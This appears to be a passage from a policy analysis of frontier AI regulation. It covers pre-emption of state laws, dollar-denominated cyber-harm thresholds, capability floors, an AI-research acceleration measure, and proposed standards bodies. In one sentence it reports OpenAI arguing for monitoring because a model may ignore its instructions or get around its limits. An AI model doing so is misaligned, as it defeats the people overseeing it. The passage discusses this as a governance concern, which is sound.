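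House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". But its audit requirement was stricter than any state's, since even Illinois requires only one audit a year. Pre-emption need not weaken the rules for frontier developers, but it would leave states unable to respond if the federal audits proved superficial.

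By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected nothing from Congress before the elections except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs. Democrats then won both houses. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters of the draft will have to start again in a House run by the party that rejected it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

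OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls this "reverse federalism", in which the states converge on a common baseline that then becomes the national standard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. He also endorsed four more Californian bills in September. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would register AI auditors and require them to be independent.

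OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out a federal plan that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models, the government's main institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes the blueprint for specifying pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on.

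That imbalance matters because pre-emption can start at once, while a testing regime takes years to build. If Congress froze state laws for three years and the federal agency needed two years to write its tests, developers would have neither state duties nor working federal ones for those two years. Congress could avoid the gap by lifting each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty was in effect, much as the deference provisions do.

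### One document for two regulators

A developer can partly reconcile California's and the EU's requirements without any change in the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so a single assessment can cover both. This saves work, but each regulator still judges the document under its own law.

Under mutual recognition, one regulator would accept a document because another had approved it. Regulators currently have few approvals they could recognize in this way. California does not rule on whether a framework is adequate, so Europe's AI Office has no Californian decision to accept. The AI Office does examine a developer's reasoning, but the American deference provisions apply only to federal rules, so states could not use them to accept a European assessment.

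A shared form for incident reports would be easier to agree on. A developer could record what happened, which model was involved, who was hurt and when its staff found out, then send the same file to every authority. Each authority would still apply its own definition and deadline, but the developer wouldn't have to write a separate report for each one, and officials could compare reports across borders.

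### Expected harm as a common unit

Legal recognition can't show whether one company's threshold is stricter than another's. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose converting every threshold into expected harm in dollars per year, using their formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success).

They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure, and estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For business email fraud, they assume 2 million attempts a year without AI. The model adds 15% more attempts, a fifth of the new attempts succeed, and each success costs $250,000:

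2,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $15 billion

All ten kinds together total $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. To get the total below $1 billion, the developer would have to restrict access until the exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, fell below about 0.015 (1 ÷ 67.9).

The table gives the added harm per year for three estimates of the global cost of cybercrime without AI. "Trusted access" means that only customers who pass identity checks can use the model.

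| Release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion (central) | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
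| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

These figures are less precise than they look. The $500 billion comes from an outside estimate, but Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide it among the ten kinds of crime, how many attacks AI would add, and how much each type of release would reduce exposure. They describe these inputs as their own assumptions and the 1.5% as an illustration.

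Public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. This holds at all three estimates of that cost. It also holds if defenders use AI to cancel out all the added phishing, email fraud and other common crime, which would leave about $18 billion on the central estimate. Even the lowest public-interface figure would fall below $1 billion only if the assumed number of extra attacks were almost 14 times too high.

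The conclusion about trusted access is much less certain. Its figures are below $1 billion in every column, but the highest would rise to $1.26 billion if identity checks let through twice as much harm as assumed. Nobody has measured how well such checks keep attackers out.

Even the secure conclusion is less useful than it sounds. By the same method, a model that could not complete a single simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through common crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out public access to models that companies were already selling before Mythos Preview. The limit also isn't comparable with California's $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident, because the estimated total combines many small incidents.

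The method's most practical result is a list of things for auditors to measure: how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks work, how often criminals take over customers' accounts, and how well the developer protects its weights. Auditors could use these measurements to judge a developer's claim that access is "restricted".

### A common floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyberattacks that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could even once complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Every developer would run the test with the same tools, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs fixed in advance. No model released before 2026 had completed the simulation. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview would both have triggered the floor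 in spring 2026, although Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold.

The first of two higher steps would cover models that find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves, and the second would cover models that carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets. Automated systems have already found more than 200 unknown flaws in open-source software, so some AI has reached the lower of these steps for that kind of target.

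The floor would apply only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. This rule is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the proposed Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success is always enough to meet it. For example, one completion in ten runs gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%.

The chance of triggering the floor therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes 5% of its runs has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten runs (1 − 0.95^10) and a 92% chance in fifty. A developer hoping to stay below the floor would prefer fewer runs, so someone other than the developer should choose the number.

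Outsiders with access to a model could already check it against this floor, but no existing law enforces a shared minimum. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 could eventually make one binding. By December, the strongest models were solving a harder range in every completed run, so the lowest step would now mainly affect developers further behind. It would still be useful because some of those developers publish no cyber threshold.

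### Why biology has no usable floor

In principle, the same formula works for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Researchers can compare their cybersecurity assumptions with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide such records for the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of passing each one. Models already score close to the maximum on tests of planning, which mostly requires information. The stages that require materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill are harder to pass and to test.

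High planning scores are weak evidence of danger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 0.1% chance of completing all the other stages, for an overall chance of 0.05%. A model that guarantees a workable plan only doubles the overall chance, to 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of completing the other stages to 1% increases the overall chance tenfold, to 0.5%, without improving planning.

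A useful floor would therefore be based on how much a model helps with the hard stages. No existing test has all three of the following properties: it covers the whole attack, remains difficult for current models and has been checked by several organisations. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but other researchers can't repeat them. Panels of specialists could provide the missing evidence by estimating how much a model helps at each stage. The floor might then apply when, for example, a model doubles the overall chance of success and most of the gain comes from the hard stages.

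That would take time, and the stages that are now hard may become easier. Anterola and colleagues warn that specialised design software and laboratory automation are already lowering some of the practical barriers. In the meantime, developers will have to keep relying on precautionary classification.

### Five times the trend

The three leading companies' thresholds for automated AI research are close enough that a shared minimum threshold could apply now. A model would reach that minimum by causing AI progress to run at five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

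Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They compare a company's newest leading model with one that it released at least three months earlier. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

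Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times the trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

Researchers have to calculate the earlier trend from a fixed period. If they recalculated it every year, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and a company might never reach five times the latest trend.

Every leading company should be able to accept this floor because it uses the threshold that requires the most acceleration, but that also means the warning will come late. The measure is also backward-looking, since a model's score reflects the research that produced it and not any help it gives in developing the next model. A company could delay the warning further by postponing a release, unless auditors could test its unreleased models.

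### Whether OpenAI's falling loss crosses the floor

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it on its own code, using base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

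Seven is more than five, and the acceleration appears to have lasted longer than three months. If the floor used loss as its yardstick, OpenAI would have crossed it. But the floor uses benchmark scores, which also depend on reinforcement learning and on how much computation a model uses to answer. Suppose pretraining normally accounts for a quarter of the rise in the index, and the other sources of progress continue at their old pace. If scores rise in step with falling loss, total progress would be

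(0.25 × 7) + (0.75 × 1) = 2.5 times the trend,

only half of what the floor requires. Pretraining would have to account for two-thirds of normal progress for the total to reach five.

The acceleration would look larger than sevenfold if progress were measured by how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, each further drop in loss requires a bigger multiple of compute than the last. METR notes that these laws would have predicted a slowdown.

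The cause of the faster progress is also uncertain. The floor's wording requires that a model caused it, but the calculation measures only the pace, and more chips or a better method invented by people could produce the same numbers. Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. This is a good reason for the floor to trigger an investigation, but a weaker reason for it to stop a company's work.

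METR's estimate is a strong reason to calculate OpenAI's index scores over the same months, including scores for its unreleased models. The estimate does not establish whether OpenAI has reached the proposed floor.

### Who would measure and who would enforce

A common minimum standard needs an organisation to run the tests and one that can act on the results. The main candidates can rarely do both.

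| Route | Who measures | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Nobody |
| ISO and European standards | The developer, or an assessor it hires | Regulators or customers, if a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Government AI institutes in the UK and US | The institute, when developers give it access | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | The Office, or experts it appoints | The European Commission |
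| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority | The authority, over companies that choose to join |
| OpenAI's proposed federal law | Independent assessors and CAISI | The federal government |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes advice on testing and helps its members share information about threats. Such a group can move quickly because the people who write the advice also run the tests. But it cannot make members follow its advice, and they have an interest in recommending what they already do.

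ISO standards are voluntary too, but laws can give standards force. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk applications, but frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice instead. In the United States, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework uses national and international standards, so a good standard for frontier AI could influence company policies without a new law.

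Standards bodies are slow, and two assessors can interpret a general standard differently. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation's plan to reduce these differences in interpretation by turning international standards into criteria that assessors in different places can use. The foundation wants companies' safety practices to work across organisations, countries and supply chains.

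Government institutes are in the best position to evaluate frontier models, because they can give several companies' models the same test and have no product to sell. The UK and American institutes rely on developers for early access to models. Legal powers to require access would end that reliance, but companies may share less with an institute whose findings could lead to a fine. The EU has accepted this trade-off by giving its AI Office legal powers.

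### A regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis thought the organisation would need a lot of money to attract skilled staff and run large-scale tests, and expected most of it to come from the industry.

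Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and that early design choices would decide whether it worked. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI".

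The comparison with FINRA leaves out the legal backing that makes FINRA powerful. American law requires most brokers to join it, a federal agency supervises it, and a broker that it expels generally can't do business with the public. An AI developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models. The authority could announce that a member had failed a test, and large customers might refuse to buy from companies outside it, but neither penalty is as strong as losing the right to trade.

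Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His concern is reasonable, because three large companies could choose tests they already run and a smaller rival can't afford. Cohere also has an interest in looser rules, since its framework came last in SaferAI's comparison. Seats for smaller companies, fees based on revenue and government approval of the rules would address much of his objection.

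Other opponents have more political influence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" (The Straits Times), so the authority may struggle to get the federal backing that FINRA has.

### OpenAI's proposals for shared standards

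OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in July for an international forum led by the United States. Under his plan, the forum would set standards, analyze risks and provide AI technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In September, Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules only for the few laboratories with the most capable models. He wanted industry standards to start with monitoring, because developers need to notice when a model ignores its instructions or gets around its limits. He also called for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also proposed common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) connects the proposals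 to talks between the United States and China.

The November proposals went further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, OpenAI wrote that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

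Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". His criticism is reasonable, because a limit that can always be moved may never stop anyone. But the requirement to show sufficient safeguards is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it could become a real limit if someone outside the companies set the thresholds and judged the evidence.

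Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and it remains informative after models reach top scores on an exam. It works as a shared metric only if every company uses the same text and, because models divide text into tokens differently, the same units. The text would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. A government institute could keep the text and run the measurement if companies gave it access to their base models.

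More basically, perplexity doesn't measure most of what a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at carrying out long tasks. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. To limit dangerous capabilities, regulators would still need to test for them directly, but they could use perplexity as an early sign that those tests are due.

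Any limit also needs someone who can stop a developer that exceeds it. Lehane proposes a federal law for American laboratories. Altman's forum would reward other countries with access to technology, which would give it some influence over countries that depend on American models but much less over China, whose companies build their own.
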